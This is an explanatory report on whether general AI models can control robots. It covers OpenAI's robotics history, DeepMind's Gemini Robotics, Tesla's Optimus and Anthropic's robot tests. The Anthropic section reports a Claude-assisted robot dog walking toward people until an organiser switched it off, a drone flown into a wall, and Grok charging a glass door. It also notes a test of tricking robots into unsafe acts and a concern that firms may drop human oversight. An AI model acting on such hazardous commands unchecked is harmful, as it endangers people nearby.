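### Do robots still need specialised models?

Roboticists disagree about how much general models will be able to do in controlling robots. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said Astra had shocked people in the field but was "not very useful" for now.

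The best argument for specialised models is still that a small model on board the robot can react quickly and work offline. But Yu and colleagues' Astra also failed at tasks like unscrewing a cap, where nothing moves while the model computes its next action, so delay isn't the only difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in simulation, where Astra completed 11.1% of tasks designed to be easy to understand but to require the robot to turn and move an object at the same time.

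Nvidia is supporting both approaches. Docca reports that at a robotics conference in November, it launched GR00T 2 for training robots and described the use of general models as "a new paradigm". Nvidia sells chips for either approach, so its support for both is stronger evidence of its customers' uncertainty than of which approach will win.

Apple's researchers accept that general models are too slow to be practical, but say the alternatives are impractical too, because the best VLA on RoboLab fails about half the time. They think speeding up a capable model will be easier than making a fast one more capable. Their suggestions include reusing code the model has already written, planning the next movement during the current one, and training a compact model to imitate the large one. With a compact model, the robot would still run a specialised model, but the general model would generate its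 training examples, so a lab wouldn't first have to pay people to steer robots for thousands of hours.

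## Why did OpenAI leave robotics, return, and dissolve its robotics team?

OpenAI dissolved its robotics team ten weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra, the general model that outscored trained robot policies on some tests. It had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, then invested in other companies' humanoids, opened a robot-data laboratory and begun hiring people to design motors and gears. OpenAI's leaders explained most of these decisions, but some of their explanations fit the evidence better than others.

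### A household robot and a Rubik's Cube

A general-purpose robot was one of OpenAI's earliest goals. In June 2016, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed a list of OpenAI's technical goals that included a robot to do basic housework (OpenAI, 2016). OpenAI planned to buy the robot and write only the learning software. The list also included an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language and one that could play many games. OpenAI hoped each project would also produce general learning methods, and it called robotics "a good testbed for many challenges in AI".

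OpenAI never produced a household robot. In May 2017, its robotics team began trying to make a humanlike robot hand solve a Rubik's Cube, which the team thought would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017 but needed another 27 months to do it with the real hand.

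The team bought the hand, a 15-year-old design. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which existing puzzle software chose which faces to turn and a vision network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. A policy chose a new finger movement 12.5 times a second to turn the top face or flip the cube so that another face was on top.

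The policy learned by trial and error in simulation, and OpenAI's software varied the simulated physics more as the policy improved. At first, the cube's size and weight and the fingers' friction stayed the same. Once the policy did well enough, the software began to vary them slightly, then widened the ranges each time the policy mastered the current ones. OpenAI called this automatic domain randomization. It saved engineers from guessing how much variety the policy could handle.

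Akkaya and colleagues found good evidence that their policy learned how slippery a cube was by handling it. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds for later flips. When they erased its short-term memory partway through, it slowed down again.

Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then gave each version of the policy ten attempts with the real hand. A full solution took 43 steps (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). An attempt ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than about two minutes on one step.

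| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half the solution | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by engineers, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

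The best result, 20%, means two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 55%. It also required a special cube that measured the angles of its own faces. The individual steps were fairly reliable, however. If the hand had a 96.3% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all 43 would be

0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.20

A household robot has the same problem, because clearing a table also takes dozens of steps.

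*Cube Controversy* reports that critics accused OpenAI of overstating its result because ordinary software had worked out the moves. OpenAI disclosed this in its paper, and physically moving the cube was the hard part. A better criticism is that the skill was narrow and depended on the exact equipment. When Akkaya and colleagues reran their 2018 block-turning policy on the updated hand, it averaged 4 successful turns in a row, down from 19.

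The work was also hard on the hardware. OpenAI's Peter Welinder said on a podcast run by Weights & Biases, a maker of AI development tools, that an untrained policy would push every motor to its maximum speed. The hand's manufacturer ran it for only five minutes at a time and was horrified to find OpenAI running it all day.

### Why OpenAI closed the first team

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was "excited to push forward in this direction". It shut the robotics programme in October 2020, according to *Bye Bye Bots*. The closure became widely known in July 2021, when VentureBeat reported a podcast remark by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team.

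Zaremba gave his reasons in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*. The team had expected to get very far with trial and error on data it generated itself. He had since concluded that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of existing data, provided "100X cheaper IQ points". Robotics had no such body of data. Zaremba didn't say how he had arrived at the figure of 100, so he probably meant it loosely.

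Data was still short after 13,000 years of practice because all of it was with one hand and one puzzle, and none of it taught the policy to fold a shirt. GPT-3, by contrast, had trained on text about almost everything and could attempt many tasks without further training. OpenAI could therefore expect much more general ability from the next language model than from the next robot hand.

Zaremba still believed in the robotics team's approach. He thought OpenAI would have continued "if we would be a robotics company", but its mission was to build AGI. He suggested that robotics might take off later if somebody found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if powerful video models made it much easier to train robots to handle objects. OpenAI later tried both routes. Zaremba also warned that video models needed far more computing power than text models and might be too large to control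 a robot in real time. Slowness is still one of the main weaknesses of direct control.

The closure was a sensible decision given what OpenAI knew in 2020, and the success of ChatGPT two years later makes it look even better. Some of the robotics leaders, including Wojciech Zaremba, moved straight to the work that replaced it. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Wojciech Zaremba* introduces him as the head of OpenAI's language and code-generation teams. But nobody can know what the robotics team would have achieved if OpenAI had kept it alongside the language models.

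Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To work on robotics in 2020, he said, "you needed to become a robotics company", with a very large group of people building and maintaining robots. Even 100 robots, he said, would have been a giant operation that produced little data. Goldberg's later estimate of the robot data gap, 100,000 years of recordings, supports him, because 100 robots working day and night would need 1,000 years to collect that much.

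By 2023 Sutskever thought a company could make progress in robotics, but only if it committed fully. It would have to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of robots, find slightly useful work for them, train on the recordings and repeat. He said such a company would need to "really love robots" and be willing to deal with all the physical and logistical problems.

### Trying other companies' robots

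OpenAI did not make that commitment in 2023. In March of that year, its startup fund led a $23.5 million investment in the humanoid maker 1X, according to 小波. In February 2024, OpenAI joined a $675 million funding round for Figure and agreed to develop models for its humanoids. 宋 describes a demonstration that March in which a Figure robot talked with a person, handed over an apple and put dishes away. OpenAI supplied the language and vision, and Figure connected them to the robot's body.

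Figure left the partnership in February 2025 and soon introduced its own VLA, Helix. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company can't develop a robot's AI separately from its hardware. 宋 points out that separate development is difficult in practice because a model developer needs records of the robots' movements and failures to improve its model, and Figure's robots generated those records. Adcock also had a commercial reason to keep the AI in-house, since OpenAI was becoming a potential competitor.

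Shao dates the start of OpenAI's effort to rebuild its own robotics team to 2024, and The Decoder dates it to January 2025. Both could be right. Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware engineer who had worked at Apple and Meta, joined in November 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI resumed publicly advertising robotics jobs in January.

The advertisements described the team's mission as building general-purpose robots that could help bring about AGI. OpenAI had left robotics in 2020 because it saw a faster route to AGI, and it did not explain this major change of view in detail. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted training data and a chance to explore AI designed for physical bodies.

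OpenAI began building a data laboratory in San Francisco the month Figure left, putting Sutskever's advice into practice on a small scale. 凤凰网科技 reports that workers there used 3D-printed controllers to steer robot arms. They began with simple tasks, such as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and moved on to folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. There was also a humanoid-like machine, but most of the data came from the arms. The laboratory more than quadrupled in size, and OpenAI planned a second site in Richmond, California.

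If the laboratory's roughly 100 data collectors each recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 200,000 hours (about 23 years) of data annually. The real figure must be lower because of breaks, repairs and failed recordings. Even the maximum is only about 40% of the rate Generalist had reached by late 2025. The laboratory was big enough to support serious research, but it could not collect nearly enough to close the data gap.

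### From Sora to OpenAI Robotics

OpenAI was also pursuing Zaremba's other route, through video. 宋 reports that at the start of 2026 OpenAI planned to have a video model like Sora learn how objects move and collide, then use that knowledge to train a robot policy. If this worked, the policy could learn much of its physics from ordinary video and would need fewer robot recordings.

OpenAI closed Sora as a product in March 2026. *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* reports that Sora was losing an estimated $1 million a day in computing costs. The same month, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees to concentrate on core products. But OpenAI kept the research behind Sora. *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道* (秦盛, 2026) reports that the company said it would redirect the research team towards robots and models that interact with the physical world.

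On 1 June 2026 (31 May in the United States), Altman announced that OpenAI's world-simulation research had developed into a team called OpenAI Robotics. Aditya Ramesh, who invented the image generator DALL-E and led Sora's development, would run it. Altman wanted robots that could help skilled workers build infrastructure in the short term, and eventually a personal robot for everyone. He said the team's progress depended on designing the hardware and the machine learning together.

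The team had already lost important people. Kalinowski had resigned in March over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, and Bill Peebles, a leading Sora researcher, had left in April. But OpenAI was hiring quickly. 小波 found 27 openings under "robotics" on its website on 19 September, up from 11 in May. OpenAI wanted engineers to design gears, motors, complete robot joints and the equipment to test them. It also wanted managers to run data collection using factory measures such as output per worker and time lost to breakdowns.

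OpenAI called itself "a growing hardware company" in one advertisement for a supply-chain manager, who would help take the robots from prototypes to mass production. In January, it had asked American manufacturers for proposals to supply motors, gearboxes and power electronics, and it planned to choose suppliers in 2027. By September, then, OpenAI was becoming the kind of robotics company that Sutskever had described.

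That month, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was building a humanoid. Koetsier (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* that Altman favours the human shape because people have built the world to suit themselves. Altman also thinks the robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body. Parvez (2026) reports the same view in October in *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*. If a general model could supply most of that brain, OpenAI would have much less reason to keep a separate research team working on it.

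### The reorganisation of November 2026

On 13 November, 166 days after Altman's announcement, OpenAI confirmed to Fortune that it had dissolved the team. The robotics researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff joined Applied, a larger division under Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI had reserved a booth at that week's robotics conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty, so the change must have been recent.

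OpenAI said it was still committed to general-purpose robots and wanted to develop them faster. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that the company had 15 robotics jobs open. 智东西 notes that OpenAI was advertising more than 800 jobs in total, so robotics made up less than 2%.

OpenAI said it dissolved the team because it found that GPT-6 Astra and other general models could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". If so, it would treat robots as another use for its general models, like coding or legal work.

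### Better models or lower costs?

OpenAI also had financial reasons to reorganise. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and was preparing for a possible share offering in early 2027. O'Shei considers it sensible for the company to combine research teams while it cuts spending before an offering (*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, 2026).

OpenAI would have saved little on robotics salaries. Filling all 27 positions at $500,000, the highest base salary it offered, would have cost $13.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of one quarter's loss. Sora's estimated cost of $1 million a day also came to less than 1% of the loss. Mass-producing a humanoid would cost far more, but OpenAI hadn't yet chosen its suppliers.

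Computing power was probably a bigger constraint. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites people close to the company who said that researchers outside the language-model teams often had requests for computing power refused, or got too little to test their ideas. A separate robotics team would therefore have struggled to train a large model of its own. Its researchers could do better in the main group, using models that OpenAI was training anyway.

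OpenAI was looking for ways to finance robotics well before Astra's release. 凤凰网科技 cites a Wall Street Journal report from May that Altman had considered separating robotics and consumer hardware from OpenAI so they could raise money from outside investors. OpenAI decided against it, partly because it might still have had to include their losses in its own accounts.

Astra's results are a good explanation for moving the researchers, but not the hardware staff, because people still have to design the robot arm that a model steers. OpenAI may have moved the hardware staff to bring the humanoid closer to becoming a product, which is the Applied division's business, or to have fewer separate teams.

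OpenAI's explanation and the financial one are also compatible. Once a general model performs as well as specialised ones on some tasks, it becomes harder to justify paying to train both. Better models probably made the merger possible, and pressure on money and computing power made it more urgent. 凤凰网科技 found that OpenAI had not published its robotics budget or said what would happen to the data laboratory, which makes it harder to tell how much each factor mattered. It also found that, the day after the announcement, OpenAI was still advertising for engineers to work on motors and onboard computers, which suggests that it meant to keep building hardware.

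People in the robotics industry told 宋 that GPT models help with robots but are far from replacing specialised models. O'Shei would use a large remote model for planning but not for control, because a factory robot has to keep working safely when the network fails.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after confirming the reorganisation, so most of the model's training must have come earlier. Astra improved at robot control more than its coding scores would predict, but given this timing, that doesn't show that the reorganisation worked. The robotics researchers may already have been contributing to the general models, in which case the reorganisation partly formalised this work.

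### How the two exits differ

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Too little robot data, and a faster route to AGI | General models can control robots |
| Best evidence at the time | GPT-3 could attempt many tasks; the robot hand could do one, unreliably | Astra beat trained policies on some simulated tests |
| Main weakness of the case | OpenAI might fall behind if robot data became available | Astra was too slow and clumsy for many real tasks |
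| Research | OpenAI stopped work on robots | Continues in the main research group |
| Hardware | OpenAI used a hand it had bought, then stopped | OpenAI is designing its own humanoid |
| Goal of a general-purpose robot | Given up, at least for a time | Kept, with a demonstration planned for 2027 |

OpenAI stopped pursuing robotics in 2020, whereas in 2026 it dissolved its separate robotics team but kept the goal. Both times it chose to concentrate on general models. Zaremba thought these models would lead to AGI sooner than robots would, while OpenAI now expects them to make the robots work. Robotics, which OpenAI described in 2016 as a testbed for general intelligence, has become an application of it.

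The success of OpenAI's decision to leave robotics in 2020 is weak evidence that it was right to dissolve its later robotics team. In 2020 OpenAI only needed language models to improve faster than robots. Now its general models must become fast, cheap and dexterous enough to control a real humanoid. Otherwise OpenAI will still need to train a specialised model to go with them, although it will have recordings from its data laboratory, which the first team never had.

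The new structure also creates a management problem, because the people developing the humanoid's hardware and machine learning no longer share a manager whose main job is to make the robot work. Since November, the machine learning staff have reported to Chen and the hardware staff to Brockman. They can still cooperate far more easily than two companies could, but in June Altman credited the team's progress to designing the hardware and machine learning together, and Figure had ended its partnership with OpenAI because Adcock thought a company couldn't develop them separately.

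## Why do Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's companies keep building for robots?

Google DeepMind is betting that a robot's AI and its body can come from different companies, which Figure's Brett Adcock disputes. It trains models for robots that other firms build, and it kept working on them while OpenAI left robotics and came back. Tesla agrees with Adcock and designs nearly everything in its Optimus humanoid, including the chip. Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, a month after OpenAI's first exit became widely known.

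### One model for other companies' robots

Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, explained the company's reasoning when it launched its first Gemini Robotics models. She wrote in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025) that Gemini's abilities had been "largely confined to the digital realm", and that an AI has to understand and react to its surroundings to help people physically. Sixteen months later, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), she described the new models as a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in May 2025 that the company wanted to extend Gemini into a world model that could plan by simulating parts of the world.

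These statements are compatible with the modest view that the physical world is one more place to use a general model. None of them says that AGI needs a body. DeepMind's technical report on the 2025 models, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), also fits the modest view better. It starts from a digital model that already reasons well and covers what would let that model act. Knowledge passes from Gemini to the robots, and the report doesn't argue that Gemini needs robots to become intelligent.

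DeepMind also has a commercial reason to build for robots. Parada's stated goal is to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026). Android works in a similar way, since Google supplies the operating system and other companies make most of the phones. A company that supplies only the software doesn't have to guess which robot body will sell, but it depends on other firms for the hardware. The US has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, which include many that Google's software might run on.

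The plan works only if DeepMind can adapt a model to a new robot with little extra work. Its smallest action model, which runs on the robot without an internet connection, can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. For simple arms, this is good evidence against Adcock's position. But a humanoid with 22 joints in each hand could require the hand's designers and the model's trainers to work together much more closely.

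### A model that plans and a model that moves

DeepMind built the 2025 system in two stages. It first trained Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast version of its general model, to locate objects in space and work out where to grip them. The resulting planner, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), was much better at these skills. When researchers asked it to point to a particular part of an object, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 46% for Flash.

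The researchers then let both models control robots without training them on robot movements. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, Flash succeeded in 51% of simulated attempts, while the planner succeeded in 65% of simulated attempts and 65% of real ones. GPT-6 Astra, which came 18 months later, managed many tasks without demonstrations. DeepMind concluded that a planner would always struggle with dexterous work because of the extra steps between its reasoning and the robot's movements.

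Its answer was a second model, trained to output movements directly. Most of this model is a smaller copy of the planner that runs in a data centre, and a small program on the robot turns its output into commands. The planner could take seconds to respond, but the new system needs only about 250 milliseconds to get from camera image to movement. It sends movements in batches, at a rate of 50 a second. To keep the arm moving while the next batch is on its way, each batch has to contain at least

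0.25 seconds × 50 movements a second ≈ 13 movements

DeepMind trained the action model on thousands of hours of teleoperation, recorded over a year on a fleet of two-armed robots. That is probably less than Generalist was adding every week by late 2025. DeepMind also mixed in web pages, code and images so that the model would keep its general knowledge. The model succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 test tasks. The hardest jobs still needed 2,000 to 5,000 extra demonstrations each, after which the robot packed a lunch box on every attempt.

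Later versions kept this division. Google DeepMind (2025) released a planner that could use digital tools and an action model that could transfer skills between robots with different bodies. In April 2026 DeepMind released a planner that could read pressure gauges, a skill DeepMind had developed with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to TestingCatalog's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*.

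Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, was the first version to control a humanoid's legs as well as its arms. In one demonstration, someone told Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. For longer jobs, the planner chooses each step, passes it to the action model and checks the result. The planner can also divide a job among several robots.

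### How well the robots work

Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the success rates DeepMind published in July. They include these:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, whole body | Picking an object up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Humanoid, whole body | Picking an object up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
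| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

Screwing a bulb in is harder than taking it out because the robot has to line the bulb up and keep it straight while turning it. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the low numbers. Utomo looked for comparable numbers from Tesla and Figure and found none.

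Clumsy movement explains only part of the failures. In another DeepMind test, the planner scored 74% when it directed a person steering a robot and 60% when it directed the action model. If the tasks were the same, an action model that moved as well as the person would close only 14 points of the 40-point gap to a perfect score. Fixing most of the remaining failures would require better plans or clearer instructions.

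In November DeepMind released a new action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier model, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, both up from 0%. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a 48% failure rate on the dustpan task. In July Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, had said that true dexterity was still a distant goal.

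The most commercially relevant test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate but notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. If that rate is per bracket, the robot would fill a 20-bracket container without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

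### Is this a separate robotics programme?

The planner is close to an ordinary Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says the company based the July planner on Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the same training data plus extra examples of physical reasoning. The company trained it on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The extra training helped more with some skills than others. The planner scored 78.5% on a set of questions about physical scenes, compared with 73% for the general Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 57.4% compared with 43.9% at judging how far a robot had got with a task.

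A specialised planner can also fall behind general models. The April version of DeepMind's planner followed safety instructions 47.2% of the time, while Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 5 did so 95.9% of the time. DeepMind's July version reached 97.9%. But in November, on a new test of whether people could trick a robot into doing something unsafe, the general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts, compared with 82% for the July planner.

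The action models are more of a separate programme, because they need robot recordings and people to make those recordings. DeepMind credits more than 200 people on the Gemini Robotics team for the July release. For now the company builds both general Gemini models and separate models for robots, but the general models could plausibly take over the planning within a few releases. They might eventually take over some of the movement too, if direct control becomes fast and cheap enough.

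Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been much less patient with robot hardware. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, sold it in 2017, and now works with it as a partner. In early 2023, while cutting costs, Alphabet closed Everyday Robots, which made one-armed robots on wheels and had more than 100 of them doing jobs such as wiping tables in Google's offices. Some of the staff and technology moved into Google's research division. The 130,000 demonstrations used to train RT-2, which DeepMind released that July, came from these robots. Both times, Alphabet gave up making robots but kept the research on models, and DeepMind still develops models without making its own robots.

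### The carmaker's argument

Musk's case for Optimus starts from what Tesla already makes. Electric cars and humanoid robots both need motors, batteries, power electronics and a computer that turns camera images into movement. Tesla also has factories and people who know how to run them. It is making Optimus in the part of its Fremont factory where it used to build the Model S and Model X. 易 reports that Tesla plans to put its own AI5 chip into the robot in April 2027.

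The argument is strong on factories and chips but weaker on parts. 量子位, reporting on Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting, says that Tesla has to design most of Optimus's components from scratch. Musk told shareholders that mass production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gearboxes that let a small motor turn a joint slowly and precisely. That is about six times what the whole world makes in a year. All of today's output would be enough for only

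(14 million ÷ 6) ÷ 14 per robot ≈ 167,000 robots a year

or a sixth of the planned rate, with none left for any other company. Tesla will have to create much of its own supply chain, as it once did for batteries.

Tesla's camera data is also of limited use for training robots. Its cars have recorded an enormous amount of driving, which could help a robot find its way around. But driving involves avoiding contact with objects, so the data does little to teach a robot to handle them, which is most of its work. Tesla is therefore having robots and workers produce new training data.

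Musk's frontier lab, xAI, develops general models such as Grok and doesn't need its own robot programme, because Tesla has one. Tesla doesn't own xAI, though it agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in it. SpaceX acquired xAI the following month. The obvious division of labour would be for Grok to handle conversation and slow planning and Tesla's own software to handle fast control. But Tesla and SpaceX have different shareholders, so they have to agree on who pays for the work and who owns the results.

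### Targets and results

In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan called for about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, a target Tesla missed by a wide margin. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was building several hundred a week by September 2026, though the hands kept breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. In early October, *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reported that the next goal was 1,000 a week.

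| Date | Plan | Result or position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025 | A year later, Musk said Optimus was not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories |
| Early October 2026 | 1,000 robots a week | Several hundred a week in September |
| Late October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week, at least a year away | Tesla's quarterly report gave no output figure |
| December 2026 | Customer deliveries in about a year; production at scale in the last quarter of 2027 | No deliveries to outside customers |

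If "several hundred" means 500, Tesla has to increase production 40-fold to reach 20,000 a week. Tesla told investors in October that it had only just made its first production-quality humanoids, which suggests that many of September's robots were development versions. Musk's target date has at least stopped slipping for now. Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk gave the same quarter in October and December, without saying either time how many robots "at scale" means.

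The more serious problem, stated in the title of Lambert's September article, is that Tesla's robot can't generalise. Making more of them won't make them general-purpose, and it would make things worse if Tesla had to replace thousands of fragile hands.

### Money, factories or beliefs about AGI?

DeepMind and Tesla have been able to spend for years on robots that bring in little revenue. Alphabet pays for DeepMind's research largely with advertising profits, and its own chips make it cheaper to train another version of Gemini. Tesla has a car business, factories and its own chips. These assets explain very well why DeepMind, with Gemini and the computers to adapt it, trains models for robots, while Tesla uses its factories to build robot bodies.

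A company's assets are a worse guide to whether it works on robots at all. OpenAI started designing its humanoid without a profitable parent or a factory, and Alphabet was very profitable when it closed Everyday Robots.

Beliefs about AGI don't by themselves explain which labs work on robots either. *Levels of AGI*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, says a system can count as AGI without physical abilities, and OpenAI left robotics in 2020 because it saw a faster route to AGI. DeepMind could have left for the same reason, but it could afford to work on both robots and language models, while OpenAI was a small company that had to choose. Beliefs about AGI seem to matter most when a lab can't afford everything it wants to do.

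They matter even less at Tesla, which would have reason to build Optimus even if AGI were decades away. Its profits from cars are shrinking, and Musk expects the robot to eventually bring in about 80% of its revenue. He also has a personal incentive, because one of the goals in the pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 is to deliver a million robots.

How long Tesla can keep developing Optimus also depends on its finances. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating profit fell 56% to $718 million, while research spending rose 69%. Four such quarters would bring in about $2.9 billion, while Tesla expects capital spending of about $20 billion this year, only part of it for Optimus. The real gap is smaller, because operating profit leaves out some of the cash a carmaker generates. But if car profits keep falling, Tesla will have to pay for Optimus with money from investors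 who believe in the robot. OpenAI already depends on investors in roughly the same way.

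## Why does Anthropic study robots without building them?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had not announced a robot of its own. It tests how well Claude can operate other companies' robots and is developing a standard way to connect AI models to laboratory and factory machines. In its publications, Anthropic gives reasons for studying robots but doesn't explain why it builds none.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

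In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of four employees, who had little experience with robots, one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and one another's help. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how both teams started with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

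The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot. The team without Claude was misled by incorrect instructions online and abandoned the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. Claude's help had drawbacks too. The team that used it wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off just in time.

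Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. In June 2026, the second phase of the study, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered a prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks both teams had completed | Lines of code written in the whole experiment |
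|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back. It got the dog behind the ball and into position to knock it towards the start, but controlled the knocks poorly. People with a controller managed this after some practice, by noticing when the ball went off course and adjusting the next nudge. The tasks in the table are mostly programming, so the times show that a model can set up an unfamiliar robot very quickly, but not that it can move one skilfully. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software.

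Ilie and colleagues say this progress was "not the result of a concerted effort" to improve Claude's robotics and came from much more general scaling. If so, Anthropic didn't need a robotics programme for Claude to become about 19 times as fast as the company's best human team, which is a good reason not to start one. But the statement dates from June, so it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which later controlled robots better than its coding scores predicted.

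### A drone that flew at a wall

For its next test, Anthropic chose a task that could be both more useful and more dangerous than fetching a beach ball. The task was to fly a drone around an office to find a particular person and follow them, a skill that could help a rescue team or a stalker.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* says that its partner Andon Labs divided the task into five parts. The model had to turn videos of the office into a map, work out the drone's position on it, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photograph and keep them in view. Andon's staff wrote their own solution to each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passed if it did at least as well. Andon ran the tests and didn't give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which makes it harder for Anthropic to train Claude on it, deliberately or by accident.

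Claude Fable 5 did best of 15 models from three developers. In its best simulated runs, it passed every part except making the map, but on average it passed only three of the five parts. With the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's own program did. But it couldn't get from room to room, because errors in its map led it to mistake a wall for a doorway and fly the drone at it.

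Testing each skill separately helps Anthropic judge how close AI is to operating robots by itself, because a model that lacks only one skill may suddenly become able to do the whole job. Anthropic also expects that once models match competent people, companies will be tempted to treat human oversight as a cost. It compares this with programming, where people approved nearly every action of early coding agents but now let them work alone for long stretches.

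Anthropic chose a robot dog partly because one of its tests of Claude's ability to do AI research involves training a controller for a four-legged robot. Anthropic already watches for research automation under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It concluded from the 2025 experiment that Claude's robotics abilities might improve abruptly if Claude comes close to automating AI research.

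The harness, the software that connects a model to a robot, matters in Anthropic's tests too. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested twelve models from several companies with different robots and controls. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of these tasks when the researchers gave it a pointer that reported the object under it and that object's distance. A safety test without such tools would therefore underestimate what a model could do with them. Someone still needs to stand nearby, even with better tools. In a trial with a real robot dog, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until the researchers stopped it.

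### A standard that connects Claude to machines

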